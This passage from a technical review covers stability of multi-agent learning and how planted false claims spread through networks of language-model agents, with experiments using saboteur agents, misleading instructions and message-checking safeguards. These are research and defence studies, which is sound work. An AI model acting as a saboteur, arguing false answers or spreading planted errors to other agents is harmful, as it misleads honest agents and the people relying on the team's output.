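Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the work to more players and described memory loss as a damping force. The preprint, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), gives a formula for the case where payoffs are unrelated and each of n players has very many actions. Learning settles at a single equilibrium if

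T > √(e(n − 1))

where e is about 2.72. The units are such that the payoffs of a player's actions have a standard deviation of 1 when all the others pick at random. The required exploration rate is 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred.

The square root has the same origin as in May's formula, because a small change in one player's strategy shifts another's payoffs by random amounts. These shifts alone would put the boundary at T = √(n − 1), which is May's threshold for n − 1 links of strength 1 and self-damping T. The remaining factor, √e, arises because players at equilibrium already favour some actions over others, which makes payoffs more sensitive to changes in strategy. Sanders and colleagues derived the formula with a method from statistical physics that tests small disturbances of the equilibrium. Their derivation is approximate rather than a full proof.

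They also simulated games with two to five players, using 500 starting points for each setting. They counted a run as settled if no probability varied by more than 1% over 10,000 rounds, as a cycle if it repeated itself, and as chaotic if it had done neither after 500,000 rounds. The share of chaotic runs depended on the number of players, their memory and how far their interests conflicted. With each added player, runs failed to settle over a wider range of settings.

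When interests conflicted, cycles appeared in a narrow band just below the boundary, and chaos was usual at lower exploration rates. In zero-sum games, two players settle at any positive exploration rate, but play among three or more can be chaotic over a range of rates. When interests were aligned, chaos was rare, and at low exploration rates the players usually settled at one of several equilibria, depending on where they started.

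The simulations are weaker evidence than the formula about the effect of adding players. To keep the computations feasible, Sanders and colleagues reduced the number of actions as they added players, from 50 with two players to 4 with five. With five players, learning also settled at somewhat lower exploration rates than the formula predicts. As players are added, the exploration rate needed for learning to settle rises without limit, but for any given number of players, enough exploration still makes learning settle. The abstract describes this less exactly, as the range in which learning settles shrinking to zero.

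### Learning on a network

In these games every player affects every other. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, replaced this with a network in which each link is a two-player game. An agent uses the same strategy against all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Hussain and colleagues proved that Q-learning, in its continuous-time form, converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

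T > ½·δ·k_max

Here k_max is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has, and δ measures how far the interests of linked agents coincide. Adding the two players' payoffs for each combination of actions gives a table for each link, and δ is the largest norm of any of these tables. A table's norm is the largest factor by which multiplying by it can increase the length of a vector. δ is zero if one player's gain is always the other's loss on every link, and then any positive exploration rate is enough on any network.

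The proof resembles the simple stability certificate for predators and prey. Exploration supplies damping of at least T, and the shared part of the payoffs can offset at most ½·δ·k_max of it. If some damping remains, there is only one equilibrium, and learning converges to it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may converge even when the condition fails, as in the coordination game above. That game has δ = 2, so if every agent has k neighbours, the condition guarantees convergence when T exceeds k. But the influences on an agent near u = 0 add up to k/2, and a direct calculation shows that learning converges whenever T exceeds k/2, including at values between k/2 and k, where the condition fails.

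The network's structure determines whether the condition depends on the number of agents. k_max is 2 in a ring of any size, but n − 1 in a fully linked group of n agents. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter condition for networks with the same game on every link. It replaces k_max with λ₁, the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix, which also sets the epidemic threshold. The table gives the exploration rate above which this condition guarantees convergence in a game with δ = 2.

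| Agents | Ring | Star | All linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 15 | 2 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 100 | 2 | 9.9 | 99 |

Hussain and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They looked for the smallest exploration rate at which learning settled from ten starting points. As the number of agents grew, this rate stayed the same in the ring, rose proportionally in the fully linked group, and rose more slowly in the star.

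These results assume that each new neighbour adds a full payoff, so links do not weaken as their number grows. If agents instead averaged their payoffs over their neighbours, and all had the same number of neighbours, the condition would be T > ½·δ regardless of that number.

Agents that explore keep choosing some actions with lower rewards. At the equilibrium they reach, an agent could usually gain by changing its strategy, so this equilibrium is only approximately a Nash equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues give a formula for the most an agent could gain, which with three actions is about 0.46 times the exploration rate T. They also tested a way to reduce this gain, in which a central procedure repeatedly lowers the exploration rate of the agent with the most to gain and stops when learning no longer settles. In 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, this brought the agents closer to a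 Nash equilibrium.

### Random networks

In many networks, some agents have more neighbours than others, and a designer may control only the probability that two agents are linked. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Each pair of n agents is linked with probability C, the connectance, and every linked pair plays the same two-player game. If the game's two roles differ, they are assigned at random.

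Their first result is that learning converges to a single equilibrium if every agent's T exceeds δλ₁. This is twice the 2024 limit, because the proof treats the two roles separately. The remaining step is to bound λ₁, which depends on the random draw. Leonte and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

λ₁ ≤ (n − 1)C + √(2(n − 1)C(1 − C)L) + 2L/3, where L = ln(2n/ε)

The first term is the expected degree. The others allow for chance variation and grow only slowly with n if the expected degree stays fixed. Multiplying the bound by δ gives an exploration rate high enough for convergence.

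The main theorem, as printed, omits δ and requires only that T exceed the bound on λ₁. The omission is harmless when δ is at most 1, but the printed condition cannot be right in general, because multiplying every payoff by 100 would multiply the exploration needed by 100 without changing the bound on λ₁.

As an example, take one of the games that Leonte and colleagues simulated, a version of rock–paper–scissors. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, but in a tie one role gets 0.5 and the other −0.3. The payoffs add up to 0.2 in a tie and to zero otherwise, so δ is 0.2. For 200 agents with C = 0.05 and a 95% guarantee, L is ln(8,000), or 8.99. The bound on λ₁ is then

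9.95 + 13.03 + 5.99 = 28.97

and convergence is guaranteed if T exceeds 0.2 × 28.97, or about 5.8. The table repeats the calculation for other networks.

| Agents | Connectance | Expected degree | Bound on λ₁ | Sufficient exploration rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 29 | 5.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 10 | 33 | 6.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.0005 | 10 | 36 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 135 | 27 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 100 | 154 | 31 |

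Multiplying the number of agents by a hundred raises the amount of exploration needed by only about a fifth if the expected number of connections per agent stays the same, while multiplying that expected number by ten makes the amount needed nearly five times as large.

### How close the guarantee is to the true boundary

The 200 agents in the first row need far less exploration than 5.8. In a typical network of this kind, λ₁ is about 11, not 29, so the condition T > δλ₁ guarantees convergence when T is above 2.2. Solving the continuous-time equations directly near the equilibrium, where every agent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, shows that small disturbances die out whenever T exceeds about 0.36.

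Leonte and colleagues used simulations to find the boundary, which they defined as the smallest exploration rate at which all 50 runs of 4,000 rounds settled. In this game, with C = 0.05, the boundary stayed below 2.0 even with more than 150 agents. With C = 0.75, learning could fail to settle with as few as 25 agents.

Much of the gap between 0.36 and the simulated boundary probably comes from the size of the learning steps. The theorems describe continuous learning, but the simulated agents updated in rounds with a learning rate of 0.1. Rock–paper–scissors consists mostly of opposing feedback, which can overshoot when agents update in steps. Including the steps in the calculation for 200 agents raises the limit to about 1.6, which is consistent with the simulations. A learning rate of 0.01 would lower the limit to about 0.7. Agents that learn in large steps can therefore fail to settle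 even where the continuous-time theorem guarantees convergence. For example, in ordinary rock–paper–scissors, δ is zero and any positive exploration rate should be enough, but two agents with a learning rate of 0.1 need an exploration rate T above about 0.13.

The simulations covered two other games. In one, each link had different random payoffs, which falls outside the theorems' assumptions, but denser networks still needed more exploration. In the two games that meet the assumptions, playing all three actions equally often is a Nash equilibrium, so exploration does not lower the agents' payoffs once they have settled. These games are therefore a favourable test of how much a group can explore without doing worse.

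Leonte and colleagues contrast their 200 agents with the five-player games in which Sanders and colleagues saw learning fail. The comparison supports their view that the number of neighbours matters more than the number of agents, but the games also differ. In the five-player games, a player's payoff depends on the combination of everyone's actions, whereas in the 200-agent games it is the sum of the payoffs from separate two-player games.

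A second theorem covers networks divided into communities, with one connectance inside each community and another between communities. When the communities are of equal size, the main term in the bound is the expected degree in the densest community. In simulations with 200 agents in five communities, strategies in the sparser communities varied less at the end of a run. This suggests that agents in sparse communities could explore less than the theorem requires, although the theorem does not show this.

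### Larger, faster and denser networks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, predicts that networks of agents will become larger, faster and denser. These changes have different effects in the models above. Size alone matters little if each agent keeps the same number of neighbours. Greater density raises the amount of exploration needed for stability if payoffs add up over neighbours, but need not do so if agents average them. Higher speed is harmful if agents make larger changes in each round or act on older information, but not if the whole process runs faster.

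The report also states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet seen chaotic dynamics of this kind in frontier AI systems. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) have since proved that learning can become chaotic in a large and varied population of agents whose interests are strongly aligned. The chaos can drive the population away from the outcome that is best for everyone, so that every agent does worse. The agents in the proof use a rule closely related to Q-learning without exploration, so they lack the damping described above.

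The result shows that shared goals do not guarantee stable learning, but not that current AI agents learn unstably. Agents built on language models usually keep the same parameters while they work together, and only the text they receive changes. The theorems on learning apply to these agents only if they adapt to one another's results, for example through further training or stored memories.

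## How errors spread between language-model agents

Language-model agents can influence one another without any learning. Each agent bases its output on its context, which is all the text it has received for the task, including messages from other agents. If one agent writes that a program needs version 2 of a library when it needs version 3, the next agent may build on the mistake and repeat it to others.

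Several research groups have inserted an error into groups of language-model agents and traced how far it spread. In these studies, extra links between agents often help errors spread, but how much they help depends on how readily agents adopt a claim, where the error enters and how many correct messages arrive alongside it.

### Four states of an agent

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, follow a single false claim that someone could check against evidence. At any moment, each agent is in one of four states:

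- Susceptible: neither the claim nor a correction of it is in the agent's active record.
- Exposed: the agent has received the claim but has not repeated it.
- Infectious: the agent states or uses the claim as if it were true, and so passes it on.
- Corrected: the agent has rejected the claim and still has the correction available.

An exposed agent either adopts the claim and becomes infectious, or rejects it and becomes corrected. An infectious agent stays infectious until a correction reaches it. A corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses the correction, which might happen when a long conversation no longer fits into its context. A susceptible agent that checks the facts before the claim arrives moves straight to the corrected state. Observers can assign all four states from the messages alone, without deciding what a language model believes.

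### The reproduction factor

Suppose every agent has k neighbours. Let the exposure per link, τ, be the average number of times an infectious agent delivers the claim to a given neighbour before a correction stops the agent. If the agent delivers the claim to each neighbour at a rate of 0.12 per unit of time, and a correction takes one unit of time to arrive on average, τ is 0.12. One infectious agent causes τk exposures in total, on average.

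Let q be the chance that an exposure leads to adoption. It is the product of two probabilities: that the neighbour holds no correction when the claim arrives, and that it adopts the claim rather than rejecting it. The average number of further agents that one infectious agent misleads is therefore

qτk

This is the reproduction factor. With q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12, it is 0.4 for 10 neighbours and 1.2 for 30. A new error tends to die out in the first case and to spread in the second. (If agents differ in their number of neighbours, the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix replaces k, as in the epidemic threshold.)

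### Enough links for a vote, few enough for an error

Removing every link between agents would contain errors best, but it would also stop agents from comparing answers. Niu and colleagues model the benefit of comparing answers as a majority vote. Each agent forms its own answer, receives one from each of its k neighbours, and accepts the majority answer among these k + 1. Each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others.

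If p is 0.65, an agent alone is right 65% of the time. With 4 neighbours the majority is right 76% of the time, with 8 neighbours 83%, and with 16 neighbours 90%. Let k* be the smallest number of neighbours that reaches a chosen target. For a target of 90%, k* is 16. A network in which every agent has k neighbours is then workable if

k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

These limits also apply when some agents have more neighbours than others. If every agent has at least k* neighbours, the average number of neighbours is at least k*. The spectral radius is never below this average, so the reproduction factor is at least qτk*. The factor is lowest when every agent has exactly k* neighbours, if such a network exists.

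The table gives the example that Niu and colleagues use, with 32 agents, k* = 16 and τ = 0.12.

| Chance of adoption, q | Reproduction factor with 16 neighbours | Most neighbours that keep the factor below 1 | Workable number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 31 (everyone) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12 | none |

When q is above 0.52, no network of this kind meets both requirements. How much this matters depends on the accuracy target, because 12 neighbours would still give 87% accuracy.

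The lower limit assumes that the agents' answers are independent. Agents that run on the same language model are likely to share some of its mistakes, so each extra vote helps less. k* is then higher, or no number of neighbours is enough to reach the target.

The two halves of the calculation are also in tension, because they describe agents that behave differently. In the vote, one false answer among 17 seldom changes the result, but in the model of spread, each false message has the same chance of success however many neighbours disagree with it. An agent that followed the majority would be hard to mislead with a single message, like the well-connected nodes in Watts's model of cascades. The upper limit therefore applies mainly to agents that one confident message can convince. Niu and colleagues keep the two calculations separate, and their simulations of spread do not include the vote.

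### When the sender's budget is fixed

The upper limit also assumes each link keeps its strength as agents gain neighbours. If an infectious agent instead divides a fixed total of b exposures equally among its k neighbours, τ is b/k and k cancels out of the factor, as it did for epidemics with a fixed amount of contact. Niu and colleagues prove that the factor is qb on any graph, including a star, provided every agent sends to at least one other and q is the same for all. Each infectious agent causes b exposures wherever its links lead, so rearranging the links cannot change the growth rate.

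The right assumption depends on how the agents communicate. A message in a group chat reaches every member in full, so adding members adds exposures. An agent that has time to write to only a few others each hour is closer to having a fixed budget.

Niu and colleagues simulated a group of 32 agents 500 times at each of 42 settings, and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents became infectious. With the strength of each link held fixed and q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when each agent had 16 neighbours (a factor of 0.64) and in 19.6% when each had 30 (a factor of 1.2). At q = 2/3, the same increase in neighbours raised the share from 26.6% to 58.4%. In a group of this size, a large outbreak is less likely when the factor is below 1 but can still happen, and it is not certain even when the factor is above 1.

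Under a fixed sender budget with a factor of 1.2, the outbreak rate still varied between 16% and 28% as the number of neighbours changed. Density can therefore affect how far an error spreads even when it does not affect the threshold.

### Six agents that followed a rule

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six instances of grok-4.3, a language model from xAI. Each agent had 2 neighbours in a ring, 4 in a denser ring, or 5 in a complete network. The researchers wrote 36 two-choice questions about fictional situations, so that no agent could know the answers from its training.

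Every agent had a private source that gave the correct answer, and a number for that source's reliability. The six numbers were 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90. One agent began with the false answer, and its report reached its neighbours with a stated reliability of 0.80. Each neighbour then answered once and could reply that it was unsure.

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours misled by the first agent | Share of exposed neighbours misled | Share of the other five agents eventually misled |
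|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 | 33% |

The figures for eventual spread come from only 12 of the questions, which the experimenters chose in advance and ran until the error stopped spreading. They stopped the other 24 after the first round of exposure.

The misled share stayed at one third because of the experiment's design. In all 420 decisions, grok-4.3 preferred the source with the higher stated reliability, and said it was unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six private sources, at 0.74 and 0.78, were less reliable than the false report. The experimenters rotated the sources among the agents, so an exposed neighbour had one of these two in exactly a third of cases, and the number misled was k/3. With a stated reliability of 0.84, the false report would have misled two thirds of exposed neighbours under the same rule.

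The levelling off after 4 neighbours has a similar cause. When each agent had 4 neighbours, the error already reached every agent with a weaker source, so a fifth neighbour exposed no other agent that could adopt it. In the ring with 2 neighbours each, agents with stronger sources sometimes kept the error from reaching those with weaker ones.

The experiment confirms that extra links spread an error further when each exposure is equally likely to pass it on. It doesn't show how often language models make errors, or how often they adopt one in ordinary work, where messages don't come with a numerical reliability. Niu and colleagues describe it as a controlled test of instruction-following, and note that it provides no evidence that an intermediate number of links is best.

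### How strongly one link transmits

An estimate of the strength of real links comes from Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*. Their model works in rounds. In each round, an agent that has adopted an error passes it over each link with probability β, and drops it with probability δ. As with the epidemic threshold, a small error grows if

βλ₁ > δ

where λ₁ is the spectral radius of the communication graph.

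The researchers estimated β by giving one agent in a group of five a random codeword and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each graph. The best-fitting β was 0.92 for a one-way chain, 0.67 for a star and 0.37 for a complete graph. The fitted δ was close to zero in all three, so agents that had started to repeat the codeword hardly ever stopped.

An agent in the chain has one incoming link, while an agent in the complete network has four. If the agents had divided a fixed amount of attention among their links, β for each link would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.23. It fell only to 0.37, so the total over all incoming links rose from 0.92 to 1.48. These groups therefore lay between the case where each link keeps the same strength and the case where the total stays the same. The comparison is rough, because each fit uses only a few points on an average curve,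 and repeating a codeword is not the same as adopting a claim.

An error can also spread through a short chain without meeting the growth condition. The codeword reached 92% of the agents in the one-way chain, which has no loops and therefore has a λ₁ of zero. Without a loop to sustain it, an error should not be able to grow in the long run, but it only has to pass each agent once to spread through a short chain. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

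They also traced a more realistic error, an outdated notice about where to find some data, through six widely used software frameworks for building groups of agents. Two of the frameworks arrange agents in a chain, two in a star and two in a mesh, where all agents share one conversation. With three or four agents in each group, the error reached every agent in five of the frameworks and an average of 89% of agents in the sixth. A reviewer in the group did not reliably stop it.

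The graphs differed mainly in how fast the error spread. It moved one agent at a time through the chains but reached every agent in the meshes within three steps. When groups are this small and each link passes on errors this reliably, the final spread is weak evidence of which graph is safer.

### Where a hub matters more than density

The point of entry made a much larger difference in the two star frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. When Xie and colleagues gave the error to the supervisor at the centre, the infection rate was 100% in both, compared with 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when they gave it to a worker. The number of links was the same, so density cannot explain the difference. Workers in a star communicate only through the supervisor, so the supervisor can stop a worker's error from spreading but sends its own errors to every worker.

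*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five graphs of six agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (2024). One faulty agent had instructions to argue for a false answer throughout ten rounds of discussion. The other, honest agents tried to answer correctly and could revise their answers after reading their neighbours' answers and reasons. The table gives the honest agents' final accuracy on 153 true-or-false statements of fact.

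| Graph | Links | No faulty agent | One faulty agent | Two faulty agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 94% | 84% | 81% |
| Binary tree | 5 | 93% | 75% | 63% |
| Ring | 6 | 92% | 78% | 72% |
| "Star" | 10 | 93% | 67% | 57% |
| Complete | 15 | 93% | 80% | 59% |

The graph that Yu and colleagues call a star appears to be a hub joined to each of five agents in a ring. They report that it carries information with an efficiency of 0.83, which fits that shape, whereas a plain star would score 0.67. The table therefore gives it 10 links rather than 5.

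Yu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that highly connected groups are more vulnerable. With one faulty agent, the complete network comes second despite having the most links. The tree's accuracy is 9 percentage points lower than the chain's, although it has just as few links.

A better explanation may be the proportion of the messages reaching each agent that are false. In the complete network with one faulty agent, an honest agent receives one false answer and four answers from other honest agents. In the "star", where the faulty agent is the hub, an honest agent receives one false answer and only two from other honest agents. A second faulty agent raises the false share in the complete network to two in five, and that network's advantage over the tree and the ring disappears.

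The position of the faulty agent mattered less here than in the study by Xie and colleagues. On a set of common-sense questions, moving it from the hub to the ring raised final accuracy only from 54% to 55%. But an agent on the ring in this graph has three neighbours and can reach the others without going through the hub. The faulty agent also repeated its argument in every round. A hub can stop an error from spreading only if the error has no other route and the hub does not adopt it.

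### The effect of the model and the claim

The choice of language model affected accuracy more than the choice of graph. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model from Anthropic, the final accuracy in the chain with one faulty agent was 29% instead of 84%. In the star, it was 9%. Claude 3 Haiku's lower initial accuracy, about 78%, accounted for part of the gap, but most of it developed during the discussion.

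The spread of errors also depended on the type of claim. On mathematical problems, one faulty agent lowered the final accuracy from 88–89% to 83–86% across the five graphs. False stereotypes hardly spread, and the honest agents almost always rejected them. The value of q in the reproduction factor therefore depends on both the model and the claim, so a group has no single safe number of links.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the model in tests with harmful tasks rather than false claims. For agents running on Qwen3-VL, the star was the riskiest arrangement, with a harmful outcome in 37% of cases, compared with 20% to 21% for the chain and the mesh. For Llama 70B, the mesh was the riskiest. For GPT-5.4, the rate did not exceed 3% in any arrangement. One would expect such low rates if q is very low, because the factor then stays small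 however many links there are.

### The same links carry correct answers

A link that spreads an error between agents can also spread the correct answer. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with six GPT-3.5 agents. They took 500 exam questions that the group had answered correctly and forced one agent to give a wrong answer. For another 500 that the group had answered wrongly, they gave one agent the right answer. In each case, they recorded how often the group's final answer changed.

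They began with a complete network and removed links at random until only a chain remained. Compared with the complete network, the chain reduced the effect of a wrong answer by up to 19%. Moving from the chain to the complete network increased the effect of a right answer by 10.5%. The group was most accurate at an intermediate density of links, and this result is the closest experimental support for the trade-off in the calculation with 32 agents.

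The two percentages probably understate how much density matters. Shen and colleagues divide each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links, so that well-connected agents do not dominate the measure. Each agent has 5 links in the complete network and at most 2 in the chain. The division therefore reduces the effects more in the complete network, so the difference in the number of changed answers must be larger than the difference in the measure.

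However, another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Shen and colleagues gave misleading instructions to one agent in a group running on GPT-4o and compared the group's accuracy before and after. Accuracy fell by up to 11.8 percentage points in simple graphs such as the chain and the tree, but by only 1.2 points in a network that their own method designed for each question. That method aims to give many links to agents likely to be right and few to agents likely to be wrong.

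The contradiction may arise because, once an error gets past the next agent in a chain, every later agent receives it from its only source and has no other message to compare it with. A chain can therefore stop an error early or pass it on unopposed, depending on where the error starts and how easily the next agent adopts it. The lack of other messages can also make errors accumulate along a chain even when no agent magnifies them, as the first section described.

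Few of these results separate the effect of the number of links from the effects of other features of the graph. Adding a link also shortens paths, creates loops and changes how many correct messages an agent receives. Niu and colleagues recommend comparing different graphs with the same number of links, which would help separate these effects.

### What checking and correcting do to the factor

In the model with four states, safeguards reduce the reproduction factor in different ways. Written out in full, the factor is

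(share of agents without a correction) × (chance of adoption rather than rejection) × (sending rate ÷ correction rate) × k

The first two terms make up q, and the third is τ. In the example with q = 2/3 and 16 neighbours, the factor was 1.28 and no network was workable. If corrections arrive twice as fast, τ halves, the factor falls to 0.64, and networks with 16 to 24 neighbours become workable again.

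Checking facts in advance affects the factor through the first term. If agents check at the same rate as they lose the results, half of them hold a correction when the claim arrives, and the factor also halves. If nobody checks in advance, how fast agents lose corrections doesn't affect the factor, because no agent has a correction to lose when the claim first appears. It can still affect how long the claim circulates afterwards.

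Xie and colleagues built a safeguard that checks every message before delivery. It splits the message into separate claims and compares each one with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts them, the safeguard blocks the message and returns it to the sender for rewriting. In fast mode, it labels uncertain claims as uncertain without checking them further. In balanced mode, it checks uncertain claims from hubs against outside evidence, and in strict mode it checks all uncertain claims this way.

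The safeguard was tested against a deliberately inserted claim in three frameworks. The table compares it with a simpler safeguard, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it.

| Safeguard | Runs with a final result free of the claim | Text processed per usable, clean result (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 13,000 |
| Fast | 89% | 21,000 |
| Balanced | 93% | 31,000 |
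| Strict | 94% | 58,000 |

The fast mode, which checks only the hubs, provided most of the benefit. In MetaGPT, which connects agents in a chain, it worked almost as well as checking everything and used about half the resources. In LangGraph the two modes used about the same resources, presumably because nearly all messages pass through the supervisor.

The safeguard had to block messages to work. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but let the messages through, only 3% of runs ended free of the claim, compared with 2% without any safeguard. The runs with detection alone also used more than four times as much text as those without a safeguard.

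They then fitted their model of spread to two of the frameworks, with and without the safeguard. The growth margin in the table is βλ₁ − δ, which must be negative for an error to die out.

| Framework | Mode | β | Growth margin | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (star) | None | 0.42 | 0.65 | 80% |
| LangGraph (star) | Fast | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% |
| LangGraph (star) | Strict | 0.04 | 0.07 | 4% |
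| AutoGen (mesh) | None | 0.26 | 0.68 | 76% |
| AutoGen (mesh) | Fast | 0.05 | 0.15 | 17% |
| AutoGen (mesh) | Strict | 0.05 | 0.15 | 8% |

The safeguard made each link much less likely to transmit the claim, but the margin stayed above zero in every case. According to the fitted model, an error in LangGraph's fast mode would double about every 6 rounds with the safeguard, compared with every 1.4 rounds without it. The safeguard therefore contained the error partly because the tasks ended before it could spread. The estimates are uncertain when few agents adopt the claim, but they don't show that the safeguard would contain errors in groups that work together for much longer.

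It is less clear how much harder a late correction is. Xie and colleagues report that a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work on average, one at step 4 after 2.9 rounds, and one at step 6 after 3.9 rounds. They interpret this as growing resistance to correction. But the measure counts the faulty work agents produced before the correction, so it tends to rise with delay even if agents accept late corrections as readily as early ones. More work needs repair after a late correction, which is a good reason to correct early, but these figures don't show that the agents have become harder to correct.

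## When more communication lowers the performance of language-model teams

Most experiments in the previous section started from an error that researchers had planted, but some teams also do worse at ordinary work when their members exchange more messages. The growing feedback that destabilises May's networks is one possible cause. Others include contexts that grow too long and a budget spent on discussion. None of the experiments below separates feedback from the other causes.

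### Teams compared with a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Decentralised: every agent exchanges messages with every other in rounds of debate.
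- Centralised: the agents communicate only with a coordinator, which checks and combines their work.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, which also exchange some messages directly.

Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less than an agent working alone. The table shows the relative change in success rate for three kinds of team, compared with the single agent. For example, +81% in financial analysis means a rise from 35% to 63%.

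| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

On the sixth task, command-line work, independent teams gained 2% and centralised teams lost 19%.

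Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read news about regulation while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft task, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looks up a recipe, places the materials and crafts the object. The teams gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although neither job needed its own agent.

Dense communication cannot explain the losses in planning, because the largest losses were in the independent teams, whose members exchanged no messages. Decentralised teams, in which every member was linked to every other, did better than independent teams in all five tasks in the table. These results favour communication, but part of the advantage may come from voting, because the decentralised teams also voted on a final answer.

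Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. The highest figure is again for the teams whose members have no links to each other. These figures estimate, from the text that agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of only about 1.2.

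In a statistical model of all 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, the number of messages per turn had no detectable effect on success. This is only weak evidence that denser communication is harmless, because Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement a single value for all tasks. With only four values (0, 0.24, 0.39 and 0.41), the model could not separate the effect of messages per turn from the effects of other features of the arrangement. They also fitted a curve on which success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn, but it predicts a success rate of 33% for hybrid teams, which achieved 45%.

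The measures of coordination added little to the model's predictions. Capability, the number of tools and the number of agents alone explained 36.0% of the variation in results held back for testing, and adding the coordination measures raised this to 36.3%. The single agent's success rate mattered more. Once it passed about 45%, teams tended to do worse than the single agent, presumably because a strong agent leaves less for others to add, though decentralised teams still did better on office tasks.

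### Where extra links hurt and where they help

In a debate between language models, each agent answers, reads other agents' answers and then answers again. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) reported that debates with few links between agents performed as well as or better than fully connected ones, with much less computation. Results also improved when the stronger models had more links.

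Much of the later work is about choosing the right links between agents. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026), for example, proposes basing them on trust. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) examines whether such methods have a clear advantage over simple random routing, and reports that sending messages to distinct, randomly chosen peers makes sparse debate more cost-efficient. Part of the benefit of sparse debate may therefore come from sending fewer messages, regardless of which ones are sent.

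A team can also become less efficient without becoming less accurate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. This result concerns efficiency and team size, and it can occur without any instability.

Extra links lowered accuracy in a study of sabotage. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested teams of two honest agents and three saboteurs, with links drawn at random from the ten possible pairs. Accuracy on mathematics and statistics exam questions levelled off at six links and fell noticeably beyond seven. The decline was steep for standard ways of combining answers, but accuracy was steadier when a coordinator gave less weight to agents with a poor record.

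Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the agents had too much information to process. But extra links also expose honest agents to more messages from saboteurs. With six random links, an honest agent receives on average 1.8 messages per round from saboteurs and 0.6 from the other honest agent. With all ten links, these numbers rise to 3 and 1. More sabotage could explain the decline, but it doesn't explain why the first six links did no such harm. Repeating the test with five honest agents would show whether dense links do harm by themselves.

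Sparse networks do worse when a task requires the whole team to agree. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) gave coordination problems to teams of 4 to 100 agents that could communicate only with their direct neighbours. With the model and prompts unchanged, only the fully connected teams consistently reached consensus. In large teams, the success rate ranged from above 90% to below 30%, depending on the network.

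The distance between agents probably accounts for much of this. In a ring of 100 agents, information takes 50 rounds to reach the far side, while in a fully connected team it takes one. However, a densely connected team can agree quickly on a wrong answer.

### A prediction from the communication graph

If dense communication harmed teams by making them unstable, the communication graph should help predict which teams go wrong. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, the May 2026 study whose stability ranking was the reverse of the actual one, tested three such predictions. Over 12 steps, its agents updated a record containing a number, a label with two possible values and a level from 1 to 9. The chain used one agent per step. The star used four agents and a judge, and the mesh used four agents that criticised one another's proposals and then voted.

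The calculation starts from a table P, in which each agent's weights add up to 1. A second table adds up influence along paths of every length, with each further step counting 0.9 times as much:

M = I + 0.9P + 0.81P² + …

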